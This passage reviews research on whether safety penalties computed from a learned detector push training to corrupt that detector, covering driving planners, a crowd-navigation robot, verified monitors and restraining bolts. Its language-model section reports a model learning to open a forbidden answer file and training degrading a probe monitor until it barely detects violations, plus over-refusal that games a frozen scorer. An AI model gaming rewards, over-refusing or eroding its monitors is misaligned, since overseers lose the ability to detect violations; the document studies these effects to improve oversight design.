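The map loss L_map and the motion loss L_mot compare the predicted lines and vehicles with annotations, and the imitation loss L_imi compares the planned path with the one the human driver took. These three losses oppose the gradient pressure on the perception modules. Jiang and colleagues do not give values for the weights, so the formula alone doesn't establish whether they outweigh it.

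As in the red-light example, the outcome depends on the balance between the penalty and the labels. Here, though, the motion loss measures absolute distance, so it pulls a wrong prediction back toward the label with the same force however large the error is. Let k be the ratio of the collision loss's push on a predicted position to this pull. If the images show clearly where the vehicle will be, the prediction stays exactly right as long as k is below 1. When k is above 1, the prediction moves away from the path until the collision loss stops pushing.

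Uncertainty removes this protection. When a vehicle could end up in several places, an absolute-distance loss puts the prediction at the median of the possible positions. There the pulls from the two sides cancel, so even a weak push from the collision loss moves the prediction. If F(a) is the probability that the vehicle ends up on the near side of a, the motion loss pulls back with relative strength 2F(a) − 1. The prediction comes to rest where this equals k, at

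F(a) = (1 + k)/2.

With k = 0.5, the prediction moves from the median to the 75th percentile. If a cyclist's sideways position in three seconds has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the prediction shifts about 0.67 metres away from the car's path, compared with about 7 centimetres if the standard deviation is 10 centimetres. The penalty distorts predictions most when uncertainty is greatest, which is also when a driver should leave extra room.

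The human recordings weaken this pressure. The drivers mostly avoided the traffic around them, so a positive collision loss usually means that the planned path or the predicted position of the other vehicle is wrong. If the network has wrongly predicted that a parked car will pull out, pushing the prediction back to the kerb corrects it. The push does harm when the planned path is wrong, but the imitation loss then also pulls the path towards the human one. VAD's training also doesn't reward collisions, whereas the other car is rewarded for running red lights.

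The motion loss doesn't always correct the trajectory that the collision loss changes. For each annotated vehicle, the motion loss corrects only the predicted trajectory that ends closest to what really happened, while the collision loss uses the most confident one. Suppose a van is waiting at the kerb, and the network is most confident that it will drive away but also predicts that it might stay parked. If the van stays, the motion loss improves only the parked trajectory, and the collision loss can move the departing one anywhere because no label corrects it. This probably doesn't last long, because a separate classification loss teaches the network to put its confidence in the trajectory closest to what happened.

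### What the planning losses achieved

Jiang and colleagues tested VAD on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 street scenes of about 20 seconds each with 1.4 million annotated boxes around objects. They took their collision rate from earlier work and do not spell out its calculation. By convention, it compares the planned path with the annotated objects, so a misplaced prediction cannot hide a collision. They also trained versions with some of the planning losses removed:

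| Planning losses used | Average distance from the human path | Average collision rate | Collision rate at 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 m | 0.28% | 0.52% |
| Boundary only | 0.80 m | 0.24% | 0.47% |
| Direction only | 0.75 m | 0.25% | 0.45% |
| Collision only | 0.77 m | 0.26% | 0.44% |
| All three | 0.72 m | 0.22% | 0.41% |

The losses together cut the average collision rate by about a fifth. The collision loss alone lowered the average least, by two plans in 10,000, although it helped most at three seconds. At one second the rate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The paper doesn't report the spread between training runs, so differences this small could be chance.

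If the planning losses did distort VAD's predictions, the distortion did not cancel their benefit to the planned paths. The comparison can't show whether any distortion occurred, because it covers only planning, not the accuracy of the vehicle or map predictions with and without the losses.

These results were a clear advance in 2023. The best earlier camera-based planner, UniAD, had an average collision rate of 0.31 per cent. VAD is still in use, and Autoware Foundation's *autoware tensorrt vad* documents a version trained only on CARLA data for open-source driving software.

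But the benchmark is a weak test of perception. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) notes that a simple network had matched the best planners on nuScenes using only the car's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration. Jiang and colleagues left this information out of their main comparison for that reason. Adding it cut the collision rate from 0.22 to 0.14 per cent, a larger drop than all three planning losses had produced.

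### Taking the objects from outside the network

A designer can remove the direct pressure by measuring collisions against objects that the planner did not predict. *Hydra-MDP* (2024), a planner that learns from several targets at once, uses separate notation for true and predicted perception. The simplest method is to compute the collision loss from the recorded trajectories of other road users, as some end-to-end planners do. Moving a predicted vehicle then doesn't change the loss, so the planner can lower it only by changing its path. The gradient still reaches perception through the features used to plan that path.

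Recorded vehicles never react to a new path, so a planner that brakes earlier than the human driver did may get a penalty because the recorded car behind drives into it. The loss also ignores any object the annotators missed.

*CarPlanner* (2025) uses a *transition model*, a small world model, to predict the other vehicles, and trains the planner by reinforcement learning or imitation. The transition model learns from recorded trajectories with its own loss. It predicts every vehicle's future from the initial state of the scene alone, so the planner's later actions cannot change those predictions. If the collision penalty uses the predicted trajectories and the planner's updates leave the transition model unchanged, the planner cannot move a predicted vehicle out of its way through either gradients or actions. It can still exploit the transition model's ordinary prediction errors, as in Dreamer.

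A simulator can check for collisions without using learned predictions of objects. Jiang and colleagues point to RAD, their later project from 2025, which uses reinforcement learning to continue training an end-to-end planner in streets rebuilt from camera images. A program that has each rebuilt object's position can calculate collisions from the geometry. The reward is then a number with no gradient passing through the collision check, so nothing directly rewards misplacing a vehicle, though shared layers may still drift.

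A learned score can reintroduce gradient pressure on perception. *DiffVLA++* (2025) includes a trajectory scorer, a network that rates a proposed path using features sampled along it from the bird's-eye-view map. The same kind of map feeds its vehicle detection, scene segmentation and planning. Training the scorer to match ratings calculated from annotations doesn't reward it for overrating a dangerous path. But if a planner is then trained to raise the rating, and that gradient reaches the shared map, training can raise the rating by changing the features that mark the road as blocked.

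### A planner that detects the obstacle and hits it

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* that a planner that drives into a parked car may have detected the car but failed to use that information. They studied Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that takes camera images and its own vehicle's recent motion, writes out its reasoning and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. They kept its weights frozen, so their tests created no gradient pressure.

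They built pairs of scenes in CARLA that were identical except for a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead in the car's lane. One group had 144 obstacle scenes at six sites, which they also used to fit some of their tools. The other had 91 scenes at six new sites with a different layout and appearance. The planned path entered the space the obstacle occupied in 58.1 per cent of samples at the first six sites and 65.0 per cent at the new ones.

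The failure also appeared when the model could replan as it approached. In 38 scenes rebuilt from real drives, a car ahead either kept moving or stopped. In 24 scenes the model had to brake to avoid hitting the stopped car, and it hit the car in 13 of those 24. It slowed down by about 2 metres per second, but not enough. In a related test with a vehicle placed 40 metres ahead, a gentle stop was still possible when the failure occurred.

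Cercola and colleagues call this a *perception–action binding gap* and separate it from two other explanations with three questions.

*Availability* is whether the model's features contain information about the obstacle. A linear classifier trained on the frozen image features distinguished scenes with an obstacle from matching scenes without one, scoring 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet every obstacle scene at 8 to 12 metres produced an intrusion.

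*Authority* refers to whether a change in the obstacle changes the path. On real drives with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance had a correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and 0.009 with the distance to the object. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the forward part of the plan roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. The written reasoning had even less effect. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of reasoning traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres, and in the wrong direction.

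*Sufficiency* asks whether the model can produce a safe path at all when it gets the right constraint. Alpamayo-1.5 generates a path by starting from random noise and adjusting it in small steps. The researchers added a second adjustment to each step:

x_{k+1} = x_k + Δt v(x_k) − η_k ∇E(x_k).

Here x is the unfinished path, v is the model's own adjustment, and E is an energy that rises as the path extends beyond a safe stopping point. That point was calculated from the obstacle's exact position and length, which the simulator supplied. Intrusions fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent at the first six sites and from 65.0 to 6.0 per cent at the new sites. At the first six, all the remaining intrusions occurred at 8 metres, where a car or truck leaves no room to stop.

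Like VAD's collision loss, the energy penalises a path for coming too close to an object. But its gradient changes only the path. The gradient never passes through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and the obstacle's position comes from outside, so optimisation can't lower the energy by moving the obstacle or making it less certain.

With the same added constraint, the model avoided the stopped car in all 24 scenes where it had to brake. The constraint was always active in that test, so the result shows that the model can brake when given a stopping point, but not that the system can detect when stopping is necessary. Cercola and colleagues also argue that choosing the best of six ordinary paths would not have been enough, because all six entered the obstacle's space in 21.5 per cent of real scenes. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that only 2.5 per cent of all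 samples on real scenes did so.

### Replacing the exact position with a learned one

A real car has no simulator to supply the position. The researchers therefore trained small networks to estimate it from Alpamayo's frozen features, using scenes separate from the test scenes. These networks act as detectors that receive no gradient from the planner. The results at the new sites depended on how well they located the obstacle:

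| Source of the obstacle's position | Intrusions at new sites |
|---|---|
| No added constraint | 65.0% |
| Features averaged over the wide front camera's image | 28.6% |
| The same, with a telephoto camera added | 18.5% |
| Features read with their place in the image preserved | 11.7% |
| Exact position from the simulator | 6.0% |

The version with averaged features overestimated the distance to nearby obstacles, which moved the estimated safe stopping point too far forward. A collision loss that pushes predicted vehicles away from the planned path would produce an error in the same direction. In this experiment, an unfamiliar scene caused the error rather than training pressure, but the result shows how such an error can affect braking.

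The learned detectors did not transfer from CARLA to scenes rebuilt from real drives. After retraining on those scenes, they could detect vehicles again, but they distinguished a vehicle from an empty road more easily than a stopped vehicle from a moving one. All the hazards in the study were artificial, because recorded drives rarely include a moving car that must brake for a stationary obstacle.

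### Telling a missed object from an ignored one

The three questions also help to diagnose a planner like VAD, with one addition. VAD reports its vehicles explicitly, and the features may contain a vehicle that the report misplaces or omits. A successful classifier on the features therefore doesn't clear the detector. The table combines the tests of Cercola and colleagues with a check of the detector's own output, which is the author's addition:

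| Classifier finds the object in the features | Detector reports it correctly | Path when given the exact position | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Safe | The features lost the object |
| Yes | No | Safe | The detector misreads its features |
| Yes | Yes | Safe | The planner makes too little use of the object |
| Yes | Yes | Still hits it | The planner can't produce the manoeuvre, or there is no room left |

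The safety measure also needs checking. When Cercola and colleagues gave another driving model, VaVAM, the same image repeatedly instead of a video, its intrusions fell to zero, but only because its planned paths had become too short to reach the obstacle. The matched scenes without an obstacle reveal this problem, because a sound planner should keep driving in them.

A clear fault in the detector would not prove that the planning loss caused it. To test this, a team could train VAD twice, once with a stop-gradient on the predicted vehicles inside the collision loss and once without, and compare both sets of predictions with the annotations. If the collision loss distorts perception, the network trained without the stop-gradient should tend to predict vehicles farther from the planned path than their annotated positions, especially vehicles whose movements are hardest to predict.

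## A crowd-navigation robot trained with perception gradients open, blocked and frozen

In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues made a similar comparison for a robot that drives through crowds. They trained one navigation system, JESSI, with perception open to the policy's gradient, blocked from it, or frozen. The results show how protecting perception affects the robot's performance, but not whether a penalty would have damaged perception, because JESSI's penalties don't depend on its detector's output.

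### From laser scans to wheel commands

The robot measures distances with a LiDAR, a laser scanner. Its perception module, the detector, takes the five latest scans, each with 100 distances, and outputs ten candidate people. Each candidate has an estimated position and velocity, with their uncertainties, and a confidence score, which estimates the probability that the candidate is a real person.

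The policy combines the ten candidates using weights derived from their confidence scores, so a candidate with a low score has little influence on where the robot goes. The policy also receives features of the latest scan from the perception module's early layers, so it can react to an object that the detector doesn't report as a person. A fixed geometric routine uses the same scan to limit the available speeds and turns, which helps the robot avoid walls and furniture.

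Training has three stages. The perception module first learns from the simulator's labels for about 20 hours. The policy then imitates an existing planner for ten minutes, and finally learns by reinforcement learning for about seven hours. Only this last stage differs between the three versions:

| Version | Policy's gradient reaches perception | Perception keeps learning from labels |
|---|---|---|
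| Open | Yes | Yes, with a loss weight of 0.05 |
| Blocked | No, because of a stop-gradient at the policy's input | Yes, with a loss weight of 0.05 |
| Frozen | No | No |

### Small differences between the three robots

All three robots trained among five simulated people and three obstacles. The people did not react to the robot during training, so it had to do all the avoiding, but they did react to it in the tests. The first test used nine kinds of scene, three of them new to the robots, with one to ten people and one to five obstacles:

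| First test | Open | Blocked | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 94.2% | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| Hit a person | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Hit an obstacle | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Ran out of time | 4.0% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Share of the path more than 0.5 m from everyone | 90.1% | 88.2% | 87.9% |
| Average time to the goal | 18.25 s | 17.88 s | 18.03 s |

The second test took place in a more open space, where stationary people served as the obstacles:

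| Second test | Open | Blocked | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 99.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Hit a person or an obstacle | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ran out of time | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Share of the path more than 0.5 m from everyone | 89.7% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Average time to the goal | 20.55 s | 19.82 s | 19.73 s |

The paper reports no confidence intervals and does not give the number of test episodes or training runs. By the author's calculation, each robot would need about 9,800 test episodes for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 94.2 and 95.1 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and even that would not account for chance variation between training runs. The collision rates are also inconclusive. In 1,000 episodes, 0.3 per cent would be three collisions, and if two equally safe robots had three collisions between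 them, one robot would have all three about a quarter of the time.

The difference in distance from people is more consistent. The open version kept about two percentage points more of its path clear of people in both tests, and it moved most smoothly. Van Der Meer and colleagues suggest that letting the policy's gradient reach perception slightly improves social behaviour. However, the same trained networks probably took both tests, so the second test can't rule out a lucky training run. The reward also penalises only distances below 0.2 metres, so the extra clearance at 0.5 metres may be a side effect of a more cautious policy. More caution would fit the open version's slower trips and its higher timeout rate in the first test.

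Protecting perception therefore cost the robot about two points of clearance at most, and had no visible cost in success.

### When freezing is expensive

Freezing worked for JESSI because its perception module had already learned to find people in laser scans. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found that freezing failed with robot arms. They added a smaller, untrained network, which produces the arm's movements, to a network trained on images and text from the web. When they froze the original network, the robot's performance was 0 per cent because the frozen features lacked information the task required.

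Leaving the gradient open also let the new network's gradients degrade what the original one had learned, which slowed training and made the robot worse at following instructions. In one case, the robot was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of rubbish instead. The remedy was a stop-gradient between the two networks and a separate training signal for the original one, which learned to predict simplified versions of the movements and continued to train on ordinary images and text. A survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), gives the same reason for blocking these gradients.

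This damage came from attaching an untrained module, not from a penalty that rewards misperception. Still, the result suggests that a stop-gradient does little harm to performance if perception has another source of training, and that freezing does little harm only if perception already provides what the policy needs.

### A lower confidence score erases no penalty

In JESSI, the simulator calculates the penalties from the true distance between the robot and the nearest person. The robot loses 0.5 for hitting a person and 0.05 for hitting an obstacle, and gains 1 for reaching the goal. If it comes within 0.2 metres of a person without touching them, it loses a smaller amount that grows as the gap shrinks. At 0.1 metres, for example, it loses 0.0125 per time step.

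If training lowers the detector's confidence score for a person, none of these penalties changes. The reward doesn't depend directly on the detector's parameters, so the perception term of the gradient, E[∇R], is zero. In the open version, the reward affects perception training only through the action term. If a low score made the robot drive into someone, the robot would lose 0.5, so the gradient would tend to raise the score.

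That correction may be weak, because the policy can also detect people through the scan features. The second test gives some evidence of this. SARL, an older planner that receives only the people reported by JESSI's pre-trained detector, hit stationary people in 20 per cent of episodes. Van Der Meer and colleagues attribute these collisions to the detector sometimes failing to recognise them. The frozen version of JESSI used the same detector and hit no stationary people, presumably because the scan features still showed that something was there.

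The policy's gradient could also change what the score means. Van Der Meer and colleagues hope the gradient will make perception focus on the people who matter most for navigation. A person walking away behind the robot could then get a low score because the policy doesn't need them. This would improve the robot's driving but make the score a worse measure of whether a person is there. The 0.05-weighted loss on labels counteracts this change, but the paper doesn't report detection accuracy for the three versions.

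A rough calculation made for this report shows what could happen if the penalty did depend on the detector. Suppose a differentiable compliance check imposed a penalty of 0.5 times the confidence score when the robot drives into a person. In the formula from the red-light example, λ is 0.5 and the label weight μ is 0.05. The penalty outweighs the label when the probability of driving into the person, multiplied by the confidence score, exceeds 0.1. For a person detected with a score of 0.9, that means a collision probability above 11 per cent. The trained robots almost never hit anyone, so most of the pressure would come early in training. JESSI's real losses have different scales, so the numbers are only a guide.

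### Penalties without a simulator

Simulators are the easiest source of true distances. When Van Der Meer and colleagues moved to the real world, they went back to their simulator to fine-tune the open version for each of two robots, one with a LiDAR and one with a depth camera. Neither robot had to calculate its own penalties while driving among people.

A system that learns outside a simulator needs another source for its collision penalty. *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) calculates a collision-risk penalty from a vessel's LiDAR measurements. During training, a safety filter prevented collisions, so the agent could not learn from them. When the researchers switched the filter off, agents trained with this penalty could still avoid obstacles. A measured distance can be wrong, but it has no parameters that a gradient could adjust.

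Many rules need a learned detector because, for example, a robot can't identify a red light from laser distances. For a driving task, *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator* (2016) trained a separate network to recognise unsafe situations, and a safe driving policy took over when the network detected one.

A penalty can also improve perception if the training process knows the true objects. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares each object a detector reports with the true object. A wrong report affects the rule-based part of the reward if it leads to a rule violation in simulation, while a correct report leaves that part at zero. The detector therefore can't avoid the penalty by failing to report a real object, which it could do if the penalty depended on its own report.

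### A direct test in language models

No published experiment on a robot or driving planner seems to have used a detector's output as the penalty and compared the detector's accuracy with gradients open and blocked. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on language models in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B on puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target. A file held the exact answer, but the prompt forbade opening it. Opening the file made the puzzle easier and did not reduce the reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning encouraged it. Within ten updates, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15 to 100 per cent.

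The detector was a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations at layer 19, designed to distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones. The probe's weights stayed fixed, but the layers that produced its inputs were part of the policy and kept changing. The compliance check took the highest probe score in each attempt, compared it with the scores of other attempts at the same puzzle, and subtracted a penalty from the reward. The puzzle environment also recorded whether the model actually opened the file, which provided a measure of true violations that didn't depend on the probe.

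Fel and colleagues split the penalty's gradient into the action and perception terms described in the first section. They compared three versions of the training, with three runs of each. The first kept both terms, the second blocked the gradient through the probe's score, and the third took its scores from a separate frozen model that read the policy's output.

To check the detector, the researchers fed a fixed set of earlier attempts, recorded before this training, into the policy every ten updates. They then measured how well the original probe separated forbidden from permitted actions. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two groups, started at 0.98, where 0.5 is chance:

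| Source of the penalty | Original probe after 150 updates | Newly fitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own activations, gradient open | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| The policy's own activations, gradient blocked | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| A separate frozen model | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

Without a direct gradient, the probe lost about 0.1 in balanced accuracy because of the drift in shared layers described earlier. With the gradient open, it lost another 0.3 and was close to useless. A new probe still worked, so the network still contained the information, but in a form the original probe could no longer decode. Balanced accuracy does not show whether the damaged probe mostly missed forbidden actions or raised false alarms.

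The damage did not lead to more violations. In all three versions, the model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates and eventually solved 96 to 98 per cent of the puzzles without it. The red-light car that started with a confident detector also learned to stop, but labels then repaired its detector. Here, the original probe had no labels to keep it accurate, so a team that later used it to watch for violations would miss many or get many false alarms.

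### Harmful answers and bird backgrounds

Fel and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained two smaller models, based on Mistral and Llama, to avoid harmful answers. They measured the original probe by the chance that it ranked a harmful answer above a harmless one. That chance fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates with the gradient open, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.86 when the same probe supplied only a reward. When they added the open gradient to a training setup whose scores came from a frozen model, the original probe scored 0.67 instead of 0.82 on Mistral, and 0.74 instead of 0.84 on Llama.

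In a longer run on Mistral with the gradient open, the probe's score fell to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below harmless ones. This is stronger evidence of a bias towards missing violations than the puzzle result, although each setting had only one training run. The training code also ignored any word whose activations exceeded a limit, and training pushed some activations past it, where the penalty no longer applied. VAD's collision loss similarly ignores vehicles below a confidence of 0.5.

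An outside judge found that the answers themselves had become less harmful. The harm score fell from about 0.7 to 0.16 on Mistral and 0.19 on Llama when the gradient was open, and to 0.01 on both when a frozen model supplied the scores. But the frozen-model version refused 14 to 20 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 2 to 10 per cent for the open version. With longer training, its answers turned into moralising monologues and repeated refusals, which got low harm scores. Even without being able to change the detector, the policy could still find text that the detector scored too favourably.

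*Features as Rewards* (2026) also used a frozen model to score a policy's answers, in this case to reduce false statements. After training, the probe that supplied the reward worked equally well on the policy's own activations.

An image experiment by Fel and colleagues is closer to robot perception. They trained a classifier to tell land birds from water birds, using pictures in which every water bird had a water background. Some of their penalties measured only how strongly the classifier's decision depended on the background. Another multiplied this dependence by the strength of the background signal in the network's features, so training could also lower that penalty by removing the signal.

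When the researchers applied the penalties to the last layer of a fully trainable network, an existing background detector stayed almost perfect under the penalty on dependence alone. Under the multiplied penalty, it fell towards chance and even a new nonlinear detector failed, so the network had apparently stopped representing the background. At a middle layer, though, the existing detector scored at least 0.98 with either penalty, so an open gradient path to perception does not always cause damage.

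### Driving studies that come close

Several driving studies measure perception before and after joint training, but none isolates the effect of the penalty. *Divide and Merge* (2025) notes that planners trained end to end usually detect and track objects less well than networks trained without prediction and planning. *DualAD* (2024) found that perception performance fell slightly when its detector was trained inside UniAD and VAD. But joint training adds other losses besides VAD's collision loss, and these compete for the same features and could explain the whole decline.

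*Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) separates perception losses from planning losses in a planner called HiP-AD and reports both detection scores and driving results. It is a poor test of this pressure because *HiP-AD* (2025) uses no constraint losses in planning, so there is no collision penalty that training could lower by moving or hiding a predicted vehicle.

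### The missing robot experiment

JESSI would suit the missing experiment well, because its simulator has the true positions of everyone in the scene. A team could train four versions that differ only in how they calculate the penalty for approaching people:

- from true distances, as now
- from the detector's positions and confidence scores, with the gradient open
- from the same positions and scores, with a stop-gradient where they enter the penalty
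- from a frozen copy of the detector

In every version, the policy's gradient would still reach perception through the policy's input, and the label weight would stay at 0.05. The important comparison is between the second and third versions, which differ only in the perception term. Ordinary policy-gradient code omits that term, so the team would have to add it to the second version.

Every version should then process the same labelled scans, recorded before this stage of training. The team should count missed people, separating out those who are half hidden and those in the robot's path. It should also measure whether the reported positions shift away from the robot. During driving tests, the simulator should record both true and reported close approaches. Ten training runs per version would take about 280 hours on the single graphics card that Van Der Meer and colleagues used.

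| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The open version misses more people than the stop-gradient version and has more true close approaches | The penalty damages perception and hides violations |
| The open version misses more people, but true close approaches don't increase | The penalty damages perception without making the driving less safe, as in the puzzle experiment |
| Both versions miss more people than before, by the same amount | Shared layers have drifted, with no added effect from the penalty |
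| Neither version misses more people | The penalty has no visible effect at these weights |

The last result would not justify dismissing the worry, because strong labels can protect a detector. The team should repeat the comparison with larger penalties and with some people unlabelled. If the open version still matched the stop-gradient version to within about one percentage point on half-hidden people in the robot's path, that would be good evidence against the effect in this kind of robot.

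## A safety monitor with its own separately trained detector

A designer doesn't need to know how much gradient pressure a detector can withstand if the safety rule has its own detector, which the policy neither trains nor uses. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) build such a system, called VSRL, in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*. The policy learns from raw images. A separate network finds the dangerous objects in the same images, and a formally verified monitor uses their positions to block unsafe actions.

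### Three pictures and a stopping distance

Hunt and colleagues need only one labelled image of each safety-relevant object and one image of an empty background to train the detector. A program pastes the objects onto the background at random positions, with rotations and flips, so every generated image comes with correct labels. In the simplest environment, the monitor needs only the positions of the agent and one kind of hazard, so three source images are enough. Training uses 20,000 generated images per epoch, with another 5,000 for validation.

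The detector returns the probability that an object of a given kind is centred at each point in an image. It reports an object wherever that probability peaks at 0.5 or more. The method suits these environments because their objects always look the same and never change size. The 5,000 validation images presumably come from the same few pictures, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the detector works on scenes that look different.

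The monitor takes the reported positions and a proposed action and returns yes or no. Hunt and colleagues derive it from a statement that a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, has checked:

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe.

Here *init* describes the permitted starting states, *ctrl* the choices open to the controller, and *plant* the equations of motion. The statement means that if the system starts in a permitted state, and the controller repeatedly makes a permitted choice and the system then moves, *safe* stays true however long this continues. It does not require the controller to perform its task well.

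The paper's simplest example is a point moving along a line towards a fixed obstacle. Let v be its speed, B its strongest braking, T the longest time between decisions and d the reported gap. The monitor permits an acceleration a only if

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv).

Dividing the right-hand side by 2B gives the distance the point covers if it accelerates at a for T seconds and then brakes to a stop. The ε is a margin for detection errors.

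Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, brakes at up to 5 metres per second squared and decides every half second, with a safety margin of 1 metre (the numbers are the author's). The monitor lets the car accelerate at 2 metres per second squared only if the reported gap is more than 18.35 metres, and coast only if it is more than 16. If the true gap is 17 metres and the detector is accurate, the car can coast but not accelerate. If the detector places the obstacle 2 metres too far away, the monitor permits the acceleration. Half a second later the car needs 12.1 metres to stop and has only 11.75. The monitor's proof is still correct, but its margin covers 1 metre of detection error and the actual error was 2 metres.

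### Safe according to the detector

The proof assumes that the detector places every safety-relevant object within a distance ε of its true position. It also assumes that the system starts safe and always has a safe action available, that the equations cover every way the world can move, and that the abstract controller covers everything the agent can do. Hunt and colleagues call all four assumptions mild. The first seems much stronger than that, because it fails if the detector misses even one safety-relevant object in any image. If an object's highest score is 0.49, the detector doesn't report it, and the monitor lets the agent drive into it.

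Theorem 1 concludes that every state s in a run satisfies safe(ψ(s)), where ψ is the detector, so the positions it reports never break the rule. True safety also requires accurate detection and a large enough margin. In the one-dimensional example, the positions of the point and the obstacle may each be wrong by ε/2, so a margin of ε is enough. The general assumption allows an error of ε for each object, so two errors can add up to 2ε and the margin would have to double.

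The version of the theorem in the appendix omits the bound on detection errors. It requires only that the reported positions start safe and then change in ways the equations permit. In the one-dimensional example, a detector that always reported a parked car and a distant obstacle would meet that requirement, and the compliance record would be perfect whatever the car did.

Other verified monitors have the same weakness. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a study of electricity grids, notes that shields and simplex architectures, in which a verified monitor gates an untrusted controller, assume that the monitor observes the true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) points out that a controller proved safe under perfect perception loses that guarantee when a neural network supplies the observations, for example when fog causes a lane detector to fail.

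According to the documentation for the published code, *vsrl framework*, users often have to translate the constraints into Python by hand. The proof doesn't cover this translation, which can also introduce mistakes.

### No path from the reward to the detector

At each step, the policy proposes an action. A guard runs the detector on the current image and checks the proposal against the monitor. If the monitor rejects it, the guard picks at random from the actions the monitor allows. PPO trains the policy as if the guard were part of the environment.

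| Possible path | Does a gradient pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labels to detector | Yes, but only before reinforcement learning | The pasted images supply the labels |
| Reward to policy | Yes | PPO updates the policy |
| Reward to detector, through the policy | No | The two networks share no layers, and the policy reads the image instead of the detector's output |
| Reward to detector, through the monitor | No | The environment returns the reward as a plain number, and the monitor returns only yes or no |

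Unlike the logic shield, this design would have no gradient to block even if the detector were trainable during reinforcement learning. Hunt and colleagues also kept the version of the detector with the lowest validation loss, rather than the one that let the agent earn the most reward, so selection doesn't favour a detector that misses hazards.

### Zero unsafe actions in four environments

Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with PPO without a guard in four small simulated environments. In XO, the agent collects X symbols and avoids O symbols. In cruise control, it follows another car without hitting it or falling too far behind. In goal-finding, it must reach a target among obstacles, and a collision ends the episode. In the fourth, called pointmesses, it clears up rubbish and then goes to a goal. The figures are medians of at least four runs:

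| Environment | Return, PPO | Return, VSRL | Unsafe actions in training, PPO | Unsafe actions in training, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Goal-finding | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Pointmesses | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

Hunt and colleagues do not specify whether the simulator or the monitor counted the unsafe actions. If the monitor did, the zeros follow from the design, since the guard replaces every action the monitor rejects. If the simulator did, the zeros are evidence that the detector missed nothing important in these simple scenes. Hunt and colleagues also report no error rate for the detector, and they did not test VSRL with true positions or with a deliberately worsened detector.

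The returns suggest that the guard does little harm to performance and sometimes improves it. In cruise control it nearly doubled the return. Both agents did poorly in the last two environments, so their similar returns there are weak evidence. In pointmesses, an agent can also cheat by hitting obstacles, because each collision replaces the obstacle with more rubbish that the agent can clear up for reward. PPO hit many obstacles but finished with a slightly lower return than VSRL, so cheating had apparently not helped it by the end of training.

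In XO, the detector finds the agent and the O symbols but not the X symbols, which the policy learns to recognise from the image and the reward. A designer therefore has to label only the objects in the safety rule.

### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) separated the representation of the world used to check the rule from the one the agent uses. The name comes from Star Wars, in which owners fit a bolt to a droid to limit what it does. The paper's bolt gives the agent extra reward for keeping the rule instead of blocking actions.

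The agent perceives one set of features, S, and the bolt perceives another, L. The bolt also has a list of pairs (φ, r), where φ is a rule about how the features in L may change over time, written in a temporal logic with operators such as "always" and "until", and r is the reward for satisfying it. An algorithm converts each rule into an automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks progress towards satisfying the rule. At each step the bolt updates the automaton and sends the agent its state q and any reward. The agent never receives L. It learns a policy that chooses actions based on q and S to maximise the sum of its own reward and the bolt's.

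In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It perceives its own position and the locations of items and people, and earns a reward for each delivery. Without a bolt, it learns to take one item to whoever is nearest. The bolt's rule is that everyone gets exactly one drink and one snack, and minors get no alcohol. To check this, the bolt uses each person's identity, age and items received, none of which the robot perceives. A simplified automaton for one adult would have states for nothing served, only a drink served, only a snack served, both served, and a broken rule. Once the automaton is in the drink state, the robot can learn that only a snack will earn the bolt's reward. In a simulation with two guests and four deliveries, the robot learned to satisfy the rule after about a minute.

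The bolt returns only rewards and automaton states, so no gradient passes through it. In the experiment, the simulator supplied the bolt's features, so they contained no perception errors. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that a commercial face-recognition service could supply these features at a real party. The robot's training could not alter such a service, but if the service classified a 16-year-old as an adult, the bolt would reward the robot for serving that person beer.

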